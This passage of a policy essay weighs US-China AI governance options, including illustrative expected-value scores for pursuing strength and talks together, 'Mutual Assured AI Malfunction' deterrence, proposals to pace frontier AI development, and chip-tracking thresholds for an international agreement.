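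The superpowers shared some dangers too. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the two sides cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. But a warhead could not copy itself or be downloaded by terrorists. Chinese companies publish powerful AI models that anyone can download, so an agreement between governments could not recall a model that a criminal already had. The US–China dialogue should cover testing before such releases.

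This shared danger changes the illustrative scores for hedging. In the earlier table, strength alone scored 70 against an expansionist rival and both tracks together scored 60. Suppose that an AI disaster would reduce either score to 0, and that its probability is 30 per cent with strength alone and 15 per cent with both tracks. The expected scores become:

- strength alone: 70 × 0.70 = 49
- both tracks: 60 × 0.85 = 51

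Pursuing both tracks would then be better even if Washington were certain that China was expansionist, but only if the talks reduced the danger substantially. If they reduced it only to 20 per cent, pursuing both would score 48, less than strength alone. An incident channel with no published rules probably does not reduce it enough.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that strength can reduce the danger. It says China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and recommends seeking "decisive technical superiority" rather than limited agreements. This approach makes some sense for accidents in Chinese laboratories, since developers with fewer chips can train fewer dangerous models. But it would not have prevented the July incidents, which began in American companies.

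The United States and China have enough common ground for talks. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and governments can write about risks without acting on them. Still, officials would not have to begin by persuading each other that the risks exist.

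The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that publishing American research could help even if China did not do the same, because Chinese developers might then build safer models. Publishing is a good idea for many methods, but a method that makes a model obey its owner could also make the model more useful to an army.

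### Proposals that combine pressure and agreement

The best-known attempt at a strategy for these conditions is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to dominating the world through AI, which could involve anything from secret cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and suggest making it more stable by clarifying how states would escalate and building data centres away from cities. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

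This resembles NATO's deterrence more closely than chip controls do, because a state could avoid attack by holding back. But NATO would have recognised a Soviet invasion, while the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. They might miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres over one that hasn't happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the alternatives are worse. Arnold's objection is strong while so many chips remain untraced, and better inspections would do the most to address it.

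Calls to "pace the frontier" rely more on agreement. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. Amodei then proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, coordination among democracies, and finally coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he supports both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls", and rejects a pause. His proposal is probably the closest of the current ones to the two-track policy of 1967, although he wants a lead rather than the balance NATO wanted.

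In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. But he thinks Amodei hasn't fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead, and he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Anyone who proposes seeking Beijing's cooperation while keeping China behind needs to answer that question, because such a plan could set off the spiral that Jervis described.

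Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replied that talks need only self-interest, not trust, and that an AI disaster could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Bessent may be right about China, but Washington can find out only by asking. The think tank suggested five results for that month's talks. The governments agreed to one, an emergency channel, and came close to another by setting a date for further discussion. They published no shared definition of the threats that would justify slowing down.

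Even CNAS, which sees little prospect of cooperation, considers it more likely on catastrophic risks than in the other three areas it studied. It wants Washington to continue diplomacy on AI safety, but more discreetly.

The most ambitious of these plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and would track chips because the governments do not trust each other. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring would begin at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, but satellite monitoring becomes reliable only at about 10,000.
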